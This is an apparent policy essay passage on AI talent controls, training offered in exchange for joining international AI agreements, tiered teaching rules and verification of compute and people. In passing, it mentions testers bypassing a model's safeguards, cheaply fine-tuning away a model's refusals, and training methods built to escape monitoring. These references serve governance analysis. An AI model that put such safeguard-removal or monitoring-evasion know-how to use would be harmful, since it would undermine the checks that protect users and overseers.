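Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone could bar foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would fix the security problem, from the models they work on. The June order showed this problem immediately. Over time, such a control would also make foreign staff much harder to recruit. Rival companies kept selling comparable models throughout the suspension, so the order did little to hinder foreign hackers.

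Visa rules affect more people. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk estimated in 2021 that the proclamation on Chinese graduate students would keep 3,000 to 5,000 of them out of American programmes each year. Many would have stayed to work in the United States, so China also gains an unknown share of the talent that the United States loses.

A rule can frighten people it doesn't cover. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, after several years in which the Justice Department had prosecuted academics over links with China. Of the respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many who considered leaving may not go. The survey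 also measured the effect of prosecutions more than of licensing, though researchers who drop harmless projects out of caution probably don't distinguish between the two.

Some employers also overreact to the deemed-export rule, treating foreign workers as a legal risk even though the rule does not regulate hiring. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents, whom the rule exempts.

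China's travel limits may have a similar effect. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China. The limits could keep famous engineers in the country but lead more of the students who would have replaced them to leave.

Defenders of controls argue that a teacher can't know what a student will do in ten years, and that a loyal, honest engineer can still come under pressure from a government that controls whether the engineer's relatives may travel. Khan took centrifuge designs from an employer that trusted him. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the June order as a last resort after testers bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic disagreed, saying the test had found only minor, known flaws. Successful controls also leave little public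 evidence, because governments seldom name the spies they turn away, while rejected students can complain to newspapers.

This means the documented costs probably look larger, relative to the benefits, than they are. It doesn't show that nationality is a good test of risk. Engineers with the same passport can pose very different risks, and a recruiter can approach an American as easily as an Iranian. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that American laboratories can protect security and still recruit the best foreign researchers if they vet people according to risk.

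The R Street Institute doubts that export controls can work on software, because such controls depend on physical chokepoints where officials can track goods. That objection is strong for models and published code, which anyone can copy, but weaker for long placements at frontier companies, where an employer already decides who can enter the building and see the training code. Checking those few people, whatever their nationality, would address more of the danger than banning one country's doctoral students, without restricting the university project with its 1,000 chips.

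## Training as a reason to join an agreement and stay in it

Governments can offer to train foreigners in AI in exchange for a commitment, such as testing powerful AI models before release, letting inspectors into data centres, or keeping certain skills from outside actors. These commitments cost money and restrict what a state may do, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. Ghana, which has no frontier developer, could reasonably ask why it should fund a testing office that mainly reassures larger powers, and training is one way to compensate it.

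### What leading states want from sharing

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues discuss this exchange as part of the geopolitical motive for benefit sharing. All states gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each can save money by ignoring them while the others comply. A state has less reason to ignore the standards if it would then lose access to AI's benefits. Leading states may also share defensive cyber tools because attacks spread across borders, or share technology to win support for policies such as export controls against a rival.

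A government's motive for offering AI training affects what it teaches. A government that wants other countries to meet safety standards has reason to teach evaluation. If it wants customers, it will mostly teach people to use its products. The American think tank CNAS (2025) advises the United States to support access to AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A state that wants to build its own AI systems should examine such an offer carefully, because it would provide applications without the ability to build such systems.

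Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties with benefit sharing. It may be redundant, or it may increase risks. It may also be intractable, because it asks governments and companies to act against their own interests and because talent is of little use without compute and data. Rivalry may make leading states least willing to share when AI matters most. Finally, strong states may use sharing to coerce weak ones. People will disagree about how serious this last problem is, since a government that shares to gain influence may intend to apply that pressure.

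### Three conditional bargains

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, domestic capacity building and cash. The benefits could therefore include training, but a state could choose cash instead.

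A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a state might defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. Training makes this problem worse, because a state's engineers keep their skills after it is expelled.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) assigns training and enforcement to separate institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries build skills and computing infrastructure. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield argues that this would keep states in the agreement because such chips are hard to stockpile. They go out of date within a few years, so a company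 at the frontier has to keep buying new ones.

This threat would matter a great deal to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, but much less to a country that rents a few chips to adapt a speech model. Belfield also accepts that the proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute. They already seem to do so, at least for reaching a given level of capability, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of six each year.

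In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether their regulators enforce common standards. Belfield's agency would instead monitor companies and data centres. Belfield compares the certification scheme to the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling those countries specialised chips, so the main reward for joining would be trade. Training would help states qualify, because some poor countries would otherwise fail certification for lack of skilled staff, even if they wanted to comply.

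### Why a trained state might leave

An example with invented units shows why training is better at persuading states to join than to stay. Suppose training is worth 10 units to a lagging state, which receives all of it in the first year. Membership also brings continuing services, such as access to models and security alerts, worth 2 a year. Complying with the agreement costs 3 a year. Over five years the state gains

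10 + (5 × 2) − (5 × 3) = 5.

This is a good reason to join. But once the training is over, the state gains 2 units and gives up 3 in each further year, so it loses 1 for each year it stays. If it left after the first year, it would end up with 9 units instead of 5.

The table compares this package with four others.

| Package | Net gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Best time to leave |
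|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training worth 10 in year 1, services worth 2 a year | 9 | 5 | 0 | After year 1 |
| The same training, services worth 4 a year | 11 | 15 | 20 | Never |
| Training worth 2 in each of the first five years, services worth 2 a year | 1 | 5 | 0 | After year 5 |
| Training worth 10 in year 5, services worth 2 a year | −1 | 5 | 0 | After year 5 |
| No training, services worth 4 a year | 1 | 5 | 10 | Never |

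Raising the value of the services to 4 units a year solves the problem because they are then worth more than compliance costs. Spreading the training over five years only delays the problem, unless the teachers keep adding courses. They could do so in a field where skills become outdated, and a new course worth 2 units every year would give the state a reason to stay indefinitely.

Holding back all the training until the fifth year also keeps the lagging state in the agreement for five years, and it protects the leading state from a member that takes the training and leaves. But by the end of the fourth year the lagging state has lost 4 units and received no training, and the leading state might never provide it.

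The package without training never gives the member a reason to leave. If services cost as much to supply as they are worth, it costs the leading state 20 units over five years, the same as the original package. But the member acquires no skills of its own, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build skills abroad. The benefits that do most to keep a state in an agreement are those its partners can withdraw, so they also leave it dependent on those partners.

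Training can ease this conflict if it lowers the cost of compliance. Suppose part of the 3 units the state spends on compliance goes to foreign consultants who test models. If local evaluators could do that work and bring the total down to 2, the state would no longer lose by staying in return for services worth 2. This is a reason to teach evaluation early, even if the trainees would rather learn to build models.

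The example assumes that a state loses nothing else by leaving. If it would also lose more than 1 unit a year in trade or reputation, it would do better to stay under the original package. The certification scheme would work this way, because a country that lost its certificate could lose export markets.

### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

Some lagging states are potential rivals of the states that might teach them. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology with such a state could persuade it that it has a chance of winning an AI race, and so draw it into one it would otherwise have avoided. They cite *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). States cannot share technology in the paper's model, so the warning comes from comparing a race in which one state is behind with one in which it has caught up.

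The model has two states, each trying to be the first to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an autonomous weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and has a fixed chance of rising by one level in each period. A state can wait, or deploy any version up to its level. A more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely. If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how hostile the two states are.

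Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of losing, at an expected cost of *e*/2. One of them could instead deploy a weaker version now. Let *s* be the chance that this ends the race in the current period, by victory or disaster, and *d* the chance of a disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if

*s* × *e*/2 > *d*.

If *s* is 12 percent and *d* is 1 percent, two states whose hostility, *e*, is below about 0.17 will both wait, and there will be no disaster.

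Moderate hostility is the case in which training could draw a lagging state into a race. A state at level 1 holds back because its version is both crude and risky. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a disaster is 11 percent when a state deploys the best version it can build, but 1 percent when it deploys a version one level below its best. If the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy the crude version at the lower risk, so it becomes willing to try, and the overall risk rises.

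If hostility is high and the crude version works fairly well, the result reverses, and training the laggard would reduce the overall risk. The laggard is desperate enough to take risks while it is still behind, and catching up lets it get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases in which the cautious version is safe enough, the riskier one is moderately dangerous, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. Their calculations suggest that it also holds more widely.

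A short safety course that made a weapon somewhat safer could also do more harm than no course at all. In an example with fairly low hostility (*e* = 0.3), both states avoid deploying their most advanced versions if the chance of disaster is above about 20 percent. If better safety methods reduced that chance from 21 to 16 percent, both would deploy them at every stage of the race, and the total risk would rise. A much larger improvement would lower the total risk.

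These results have little bearing on most lagging states. A course on fine-tuning for officials from Laos would not bring Laos close to winning a race with the United States. The model is more relevant to a wealthy state that already has data centres and wants its engineers to join frontier teams. Even then, it would be hard to apply, because nobody can measure *e*, and a small error could reverse the conclusion about whether to teach. Stafford and colleagues caution against deciding on this basis whether to help a laggard catch up, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better. In their model, less hostility never increases the minimum risk of disaster.

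### Sharing in return for restraint

A companion draft, Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, lets the leading state share its knowledge, including by training foreign scientists. In its model, two states can do research that brings useful discoveries, occasional accidents that harm both, and eventually a breakthrough that gives one of them a decisive advantage. They can also make a deal in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes for good.

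Ongoing knowledge sharing is like the package of yearly training, but with no final year. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and go back to its research. Regular payments can also fail, because as the leader pulls ahead, it has less to fear from a race and eventually stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

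Whether the deal works also depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one high-stakes example, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. With other assumptions, any large enough gap prevents a race, sometimes because the leader keeps sharing to avoid the accidents that the laggard's own research would cause. Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can hold without perfect monitoring, in some cases when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and in others when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

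The result is encouraging for agreements between rivals, but the leader keeps its promise largely because the laggard could still race. The laggard therefore has to retain an ability that a non-proliferation agreement is normally meant to limit.

### Would states get the training anyway?

A state will not accept burdensome duties in return for something it can get free. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. But they also calculated that, at early 2025 prices, moderate monthly use of an advanced model through a developer's interface cost about $18, or roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were already falling quickly, so this gap in affordability is a weak basis for a long agreement.

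Governments make competing offers too. O'Keefe expected that a conditional agreement would have to compete with Chinese technological aid with fewer conditions. Under the terms announced so far, members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization can receive training without accepting specific safety duties. If free courses and unconditional offers already provide 6 of the 10 units of training in the example, joining adds only 4, and five years of membership would leave the state 1 unit worse off.

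An agreement could offer things that are scarce elsewhere, such as long placements, access to the internals of closed models, or help in building tests in local languages. Long placements with frontier teams are probably the most attractive to ambitious engineers, but they carry the greatest proliferation risk. Help with local-language tests carries less risk and directly supports the duty to test models.

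The nuclear bargain gives some reason to think that offers of training can persuade states to join an agreement. Stafford and Trager cite research by Rebecca Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially after suppliers began to require membership. But AI courses are much easier to find than reactors, so an offer of AI training would probably have less influence.

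### Offers and threats

Offering benefits on the condition that a state joins an agreement can become coercive if a leading state first takes those benefits away. Dennis and colleagues describe how a government could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction for countries that sign an agreement. Suppose a state buys chips that bring it 5 units of benefit a year. A leading state bans the sale, then offers 4 units' worth to countries that join. The state is now better off joining than staying out, but worse off than before the ban.

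Belfield answers a similar complaint by arguing that American chip controls already affect the whole world market and are likely to last, so an agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access. This is a fair defence of an agreement that loosens existing controls, but it would not justify new controls that a government introduced to make its offer more attractive. Belfield also acknowledges that the Secure Chips Agreement could face the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

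A useful test of an offer is whether refusing it leaves a state worse off than if nobody had made it. Offers of new training places usually pass, because a state that turns them down loses nothing it already had. Such an offer would fail if the leading state also closed its ordinary university courses to students from states that refused to sign.

Even a voluntary offer can have bad terms. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of terms that require a recipient to use only the provider's cloud services or forbid it to develop competing models. Either term would defeat the purpose of training people to work independently. O'Keefe proposes letting recipients help design the package from the beginning and say which benefits they want. This would help most if they negotiated as a group, since a small state that objects alone is easy to leave out.

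### Will leading states keep their promises?

Lagging states have good reason to doubt long-term promises. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded this in 2023. The US AI Diffusion Rule sorted every country into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The next administration stopped enforcing it within four months. A state that had changed its laws to qualify for better access would have gained little.

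Stafford and Trager argue that the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume the race, but this applies only to states capable of racing. Ghana can't threaten to build a frontier model if its training courses stop. It could threaten to stop cooperating on safety or to turn to another supplier, but a leading state might not care enough about either to keep the training going.

Getting its training early makes a small state safer, since nobody can take the skills back, but it also gives the state a reason to leave the agreement. Both sides would therefore do better to exchange small amounts at a time, for example by training one group of evaluators for each year of compliance. Under the yearly training package, a state that left after one year would take away training worth only 2 units instead of 10. If the leading state stopped teaching, its partner would keep everything it had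 learned so far and could stop complying.

Donors could make their commitment more credible by paying several years' costs into an independent fund at the start. O'Keefe notes that arms-control bodies have often struggled for money, so donors may resist. A fund can't guarantee places at a frontier company, which could still turn trainees away after a change of government or management. The fund could pay for university courses, local teachers and rented compute, and a lagging state should probably give these more weight than a placement that depends on one company's continued goodwill.

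## Rules an agreement could set, and how to check them

A state that offers AI training in return for commitments has to write down what it will teach, to whom and on what terms. Existing programmes provide few models for such rules, but drafters can borrow from researchers' proposals for related purposes, such as halting work on superintelligence or sharing test results between governments.

### Open, reviewed and withheld subjects

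The most basic rule is a list of restricted subjects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than people. The treaty would restrict research that brings such AI closer or makes violations harder to detect, but not applied work such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. A technical body would sort the restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody may fund, host, supervise, publish or teach. The list of forbidden acts is long because a company in one country might hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, and the draft would make all three governments responsible.

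The MIRI draft is mainly about new research, so a lecturer could presumably still teach methods that are already public. A training agreement also has to deal with existing know-how that companies keep private. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests a test for this. The paper advises the British and American AI safety institutes, as both were then called, on what to tell their counterparts abroad. An institute would check whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive. If neither is true, it would share the information by default. If either is true, it would withhold the information, except perhaps from a trusted ally. It would decide unclear cases individually.

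Thurnherr's open group includes evaluation standards, testing software and lessons on how to run an institute. Detailed evaluation methods fall in the middle, because they can include ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The withheld group includes model weights, algorithmic secrets and "extensive development process knowledge", which fairly describes what an engineer learns on a frontier team.

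The table adapts these two proposals to training.

| Tier | Subjects | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Using and buying AI; ordinary fine-tuning; training small models by published methods; test design and statistics; regulation | Anyone may teach anyone |
| Reviewed | Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities; defeating safeguards in order to test them; adapting models with sensitive biological data | Named learners, an approved host and a review before the course starts |
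| Withheld | Frontier developers' unpublished training methods; training methods designed to escape monitoring | No teaching across borders, unless the agreement creates a special exception |

Such a list would stop official programmes from handing over a company's best methods, but people could still use public guides to learn how to remove a model's refusals. Lagging states would lose little if the reviewed and withheld tiers stayed short, but a vague entry such as "dual-use AI" would deprive them of a lot of training. Almost any AI skill has some military use, so nervous organisers would cancel harmless courses.

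A teacher could evade the list by giving a course a misleading title or by answering forbidden questions over dinner. The list would also go out of date, because a training method that one company keeps secret this year may appear in a DeepSeek paper next year. After that, withholding it only hurts people who follow the rules. Entries should therefore expire after about a year unless the members renew them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mostly Chinese group of experts with a co-leader from Cambridge, argues that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. That may be too strong for advanced chips, but it is a good reason to keep published methods off the list.

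### Teaching evaluation and safety first

Many people who worry about proliferation would still happily teach foreigners to test AI systems. A state with good evaluators can meet its own safety duties more cheaply, and its tests can find faults that a foreign developer missed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that cooperation is especially useful for testing models in many languages, because no single country has all the linguistic and cultural expertise. Much of this work also requires little access to secrets. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers can develop evaluations through an API, which lets them send a model questions without seeing its weights.

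Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. This makes models safer, but also more useful. Evaluators try to find the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance. One way was to tell a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some of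 their systems. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants a model to have that ability, because it shows whether each change to the model is working.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint safety project could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets (such as weaknesses in a power grid), or let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or its chips) than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Even verification has risks, because an inspector who counts chips may also learn about a data centre's security.

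The objection is serious for dangerous-capability tests, especially because a trick like "think step by step" needs no chips, but it is weak for most of what a new evaluation team needs to learn. A course could begin with sample sizes, test design, false or biased answers and incident reports, none of which would need special permission. Students who need to test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could take a reviewed course later. Verification would also be a good early subject, because a lagging state with its own trained inspectors would not have to take a larger power's word that everyone else was complying.

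A curriculum that covered only safety would still serve many states poorly, because their engineers would learn to audit foreign products but not to make anything. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* argues that dependence on foreign systems already forces countries to conform to frameworks that overlook their own priorities. Teaching evaluation and adaptation together would partly avoid this problem, and most people would learn each skill just as well. A team could fine-tune a model for its own hospitals, then test whether the change had made the model less safe.

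### Who may learn, and where

Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. It would also support education and infrastructure, because access alone would not be enough. They suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that have joined a governance regime.

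Excluding a state would stop its government from openly sending weapons engineers to the shared laboratory, but it would also shut out the country's doctors and teachers, who may have no say in what their government does. The excluded government could still get the skills by hiring a graduate from a member state. It is also unclear who should decide which states are "likely" to misuse AI. Almost every leading state has military AI projects, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. A leading state that decided whom to exclude could easily choose its rival's allies, whether or not they were likely to misuse AI.

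Checking the individual learner would be fairer than screening by nationality and probably more effective, at least for reviewed courses. An application could name the learner's employer, source of funding, planned work and the job waiting at home. A government that wanted to cheat would have to invent a plausible civilian career, which is harder than stating a nationality. But the checks take time, and applicants from small organisations would struggle most with the paperwork, so open courses should skip them.

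Institutions need their own conditions. A host that teaches reviewed subjects should be able to limit and record what visitors open on its network. The institution that sends the learner should have a real use for the skill and someone who will answer questions about it later. Evasion would probably involve a front, such as a university department that does unpublished work for the army, so reviewers would need to know who funds the department as well as its name.

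Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine access with restraint in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its three pillars are sharing economic gains, transferring technology along with the capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The framework also sets out what states need in place before they are ready to benefit. Readiness is worth assessing, since training is often wasted where there are no suitable jobs or computers. But making it an entry requirement would exclude the countries that need help most. A drafter could instead use the assessment to decide what else to fund.

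The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that countries with similar needs could form a coalition for specialised training and certification. India's national supercomputing centres could also provide compute credits and teach government teams from partner countries. Sharing training in this way would reduce paperwork, because a regional centre that had passed one thorough inspection could admit students from a dozen small states without each state having to prove its own institutions fit to teach.

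### Promises about use and onward transfer

Most learners should promise nothing about onward transfer, because graduates of an open course ought to teach their colleagues.

For a reviewed course, the learner could promise not to use the material for weapons, cyberattacks or undeclared model training, and not to share unpublished documents or tools. The learner could also promise to report job changes for three years. The learner's government could promise not to move the learner to military work and to let inspectors ask about the course. It would also have to make the learner's promises enforceable in its own courts, since a foreign host can do little once the learner has gone home.

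A promise never to share "anything learned" would cover an engineer's general judgement about why training runs fail, so the engineer could hardly work with colleagues without breaking it. A court can tell whether someone kept a narrower promise about particular documents, test questions and programs, but that promise leaves out the tacit knowledge that people most want to protect. I know of no wording that would protect tacit knowledge and still let the engineer do a normal job.

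These promises would stop careless sharing and remove the excuse of ignorance, but they would do little against a government that planned to break them. It could employ the learner at a civilian institute next to a military one, or ask for informal advice that left no record. The reporting duty also has drawbacks for learners. Some employers will avoid hiring anyone whose presence brings inspectors, and a repressive government could use the job reports to track its citizens. Learners should therefore send the reports to the international body rather than to their own ministry.

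### Reviewers and penalties

An international body is the obvious choice to review projects, because a leading state reviewing alone would be tempted to reject its rivals' friends and a recipient would be tempted to approve all its own projects. The body's reviewers would need more information than the nuclear agency's, who often saw little more than a project's title. For an AI course, they would need the full syllabus, the names of the teachers and learners, and the computing the course will use. They should also see all of an institution's applications together, because the easiest way to hide a sensitive project is to split it into several that look harmless.

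Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that registering research plans in advance mainly prevents accidents, but also makes deliberate violations harder to excuse, because a violator has to avoid the register altogether. The weakness is that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, though this is less of a problem for a two-week course than for a doctorate.

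Delay may harm lagging states more than rejection does. The model the students were going to study could be out of date before a six-month review ended. Letting a course start after 30 days unless the reviewers have objected in writing would put the burden on the reviewers. Applicants also need someone to appeal to. Under the MIRI draft, every member would have a representative in the division that classifies research, but the governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China. A state like Zambia would be unwise to accept that arrangement for its training courses.

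Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, if a government suspects a breach, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours and no more than 20 inspections a year in any one country. It could also demand extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities to prevent superintelligence. The council would have to approve inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently block inspections of themselves.

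A training agreement could respond to a breach by first asking for an explanation, then suspending the person or institution from reviewed courses. It could suspend the whole state only if the government had ordered or hidden the breach. Threatening military action over a course handout would be disproportionate, but the penalty has to take away something the state still wants, such as future placements or access to models. Even then, a government can blame a single engineer and promise to do better. Cutting off the country's health courses in response would mostly harm patients.

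The draft also asks governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. A training agreement could do the same, because a student who accidentally finds a way around a model's safeguards is much more likely to report it if doing so won't end their career.

### What inspectors can learn about people

All of these rules depend on finding out what people do after they have been taught. Some of it is easy to check.

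| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment records | Who attended, for how long and with which computer accounts | What they understood; conversations outside class |
| Funding | Who declared that they paid the fees or salary | Hidden payments; a new sponsor later |
| Employment | The person's declared job and employer | Second jobs, remote work and false names |
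| Publications | Research topics and co-authors | Secret work; people who never publish |
| Interviews | Contradictions, and sometimes an admission | Good liars, and people whose government has threatened them |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. An inspectorate could keep in touch with a large share of them, but it could not follow all of the millions of people who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, even if members were willing to tolerate it.

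Interviews could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and recommends holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. The MIRI draft would let the person's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This oversight would protect the person from foreign inspectors, but few engineers will describe a secret project in front of an official from their own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests agreeing beforehand on a narrow scope for the questions, which would protect company secrets.

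Lie detectors would not solve the problem. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, though a weak signal might still prompt further investigation. As a hypothetical example of how weak that signal could be, suppose 10 of 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent. It would flag 8 guilty people and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would have broken the rules.

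Whistleblowers can reveal projects that inspectors didn't know to ask about. Scher uses an American programme for reporting financial crime as a model. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports a government may care more about asylum for their family than about money. Intelligence agencies can also find undeclared projects, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states with weak agencies could rely on stronger states' findings. The weaker state would then have to trust an ally's account of evidence it can't examine.

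Inspectors can't observe skills directly. An exam can show that an engineer knows how to stabilise a training run, but it can't show that an engineer lacks this skill, because anyone can fail on purpose. Inspectors also can't tell whether a graduate's advice to a friend included something from a restricted course.

### Why limits on compute may have to carry the weight

An engineer with frontier skills still needs a large data centre, which is much easier to detect than knowledge. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

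The draft agreement would prohibit model training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². It would allow clusters larger than 16 H100 chips only in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibition threshold in two years. A trained engineer with a small hidden cluster could therefore do some forbidden work, but only slowly.

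The chip limit would affect few people in lagging states, but a university with 40 chips, for example, might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, because companies routinely rent chips and use them remotely. It would be a bigger burden in a country with slow or unreliable internet.

Compute limits also have gaps. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. A small team could therefore make discoveries unnoticed, though it would usually need many more chips to test whether an idea works at full size. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors could review its training code for unfamiliar methods. A secret data centre would avoid that check, and Scher considers such sites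 the hardest problem.

More efficient methods would weaken any fixed compute limit, even if compute needs fell only threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume. Epoch AI estimates a faster fall. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, though it acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

The balance between monitoring people and monitoring chips will also change as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project needs both experts and compute until AI systems can do nearly all of the research, after which, Scher argues, it needs only compute. Limits on teaching would then do little to prevent secret frontier development, and a hidden data centre would become more dangerous.

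### A fine-tuning course for public health

Suppose 24 engineers and health officials from Ghana, Malawi and Zambia attend a two-week course in Accra. They learn to adapt an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters so it can answer community health workers' questions in local languages.

The subject belongs in the open tier. The MIRI draft does not restrict research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the chance for developing regions to study and adapt advanced AI as one of the main benefits of open weights. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not attract broad support unless they come with access, including help in adapting open models.

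The organisers would register the course but would not need approval to run it. Students would promise to protect patients' data and would be free to teach their colleagues. The course would need a review only if the syllabus included deliberately removing safeguards or using sensitive data on dangerous pathogens. This rule is harder to apply when a health worker needs answers about overdoses or anthrax that strict safeguards would block. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, so the course should teach students to run the same safety tests before and after they change the model.

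Compute limits would never notice this course. As a rule of thumb, model training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning the model on 50 million tokens would take

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about 40 minutes on one H100 at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. If each student did this ten times, the whole class would use about 6 percent of the amount at which their draft starts monitoring a single training run.

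A graduate could remove a model's refusals just as cheaply, and neither the chip limit nor a job report would reveal it. But they could have learned to do this from a public guide without attending the course. Strict vetting would barely hinder a criminal, and it would deprive three health ministries of useful skills. If a graduate used the model for fraud, ordinary criminal law would be the right response.

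### A secondment to a frontier team

Suppose a government with a large new data centre asks to send an engineer to a frontier developer for 18 months. The engineer would join the team that plans and repairs the developer's biggest training runs.

This placement falls in the withheld tier because its whole purpose is to pass on the development knowledge that Thurnherr would keep back. It could not happen under the MIRI draft, since the host's own training runs would be illegal. Under a milder agreement, the engineer could instead join an evaluation team and work through an API, or study the internal workings of an older model. Ho and colleagues suggest something similar for their proposed AI Safety Project, an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN. Some of its research would need model weights, but not necessarily those of the newest models. The project would also divide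 up sensitive information so that few participants saw all of it.

The alternative placement would teach the engineer valuable skills, but not how to rescue a failing large training run, which is what they came to learn. They can't learn that without seeing large runs fail. A government that has already bought the chips could therefore face months of expensive mistakes. A country without a large data centre would lose much less.

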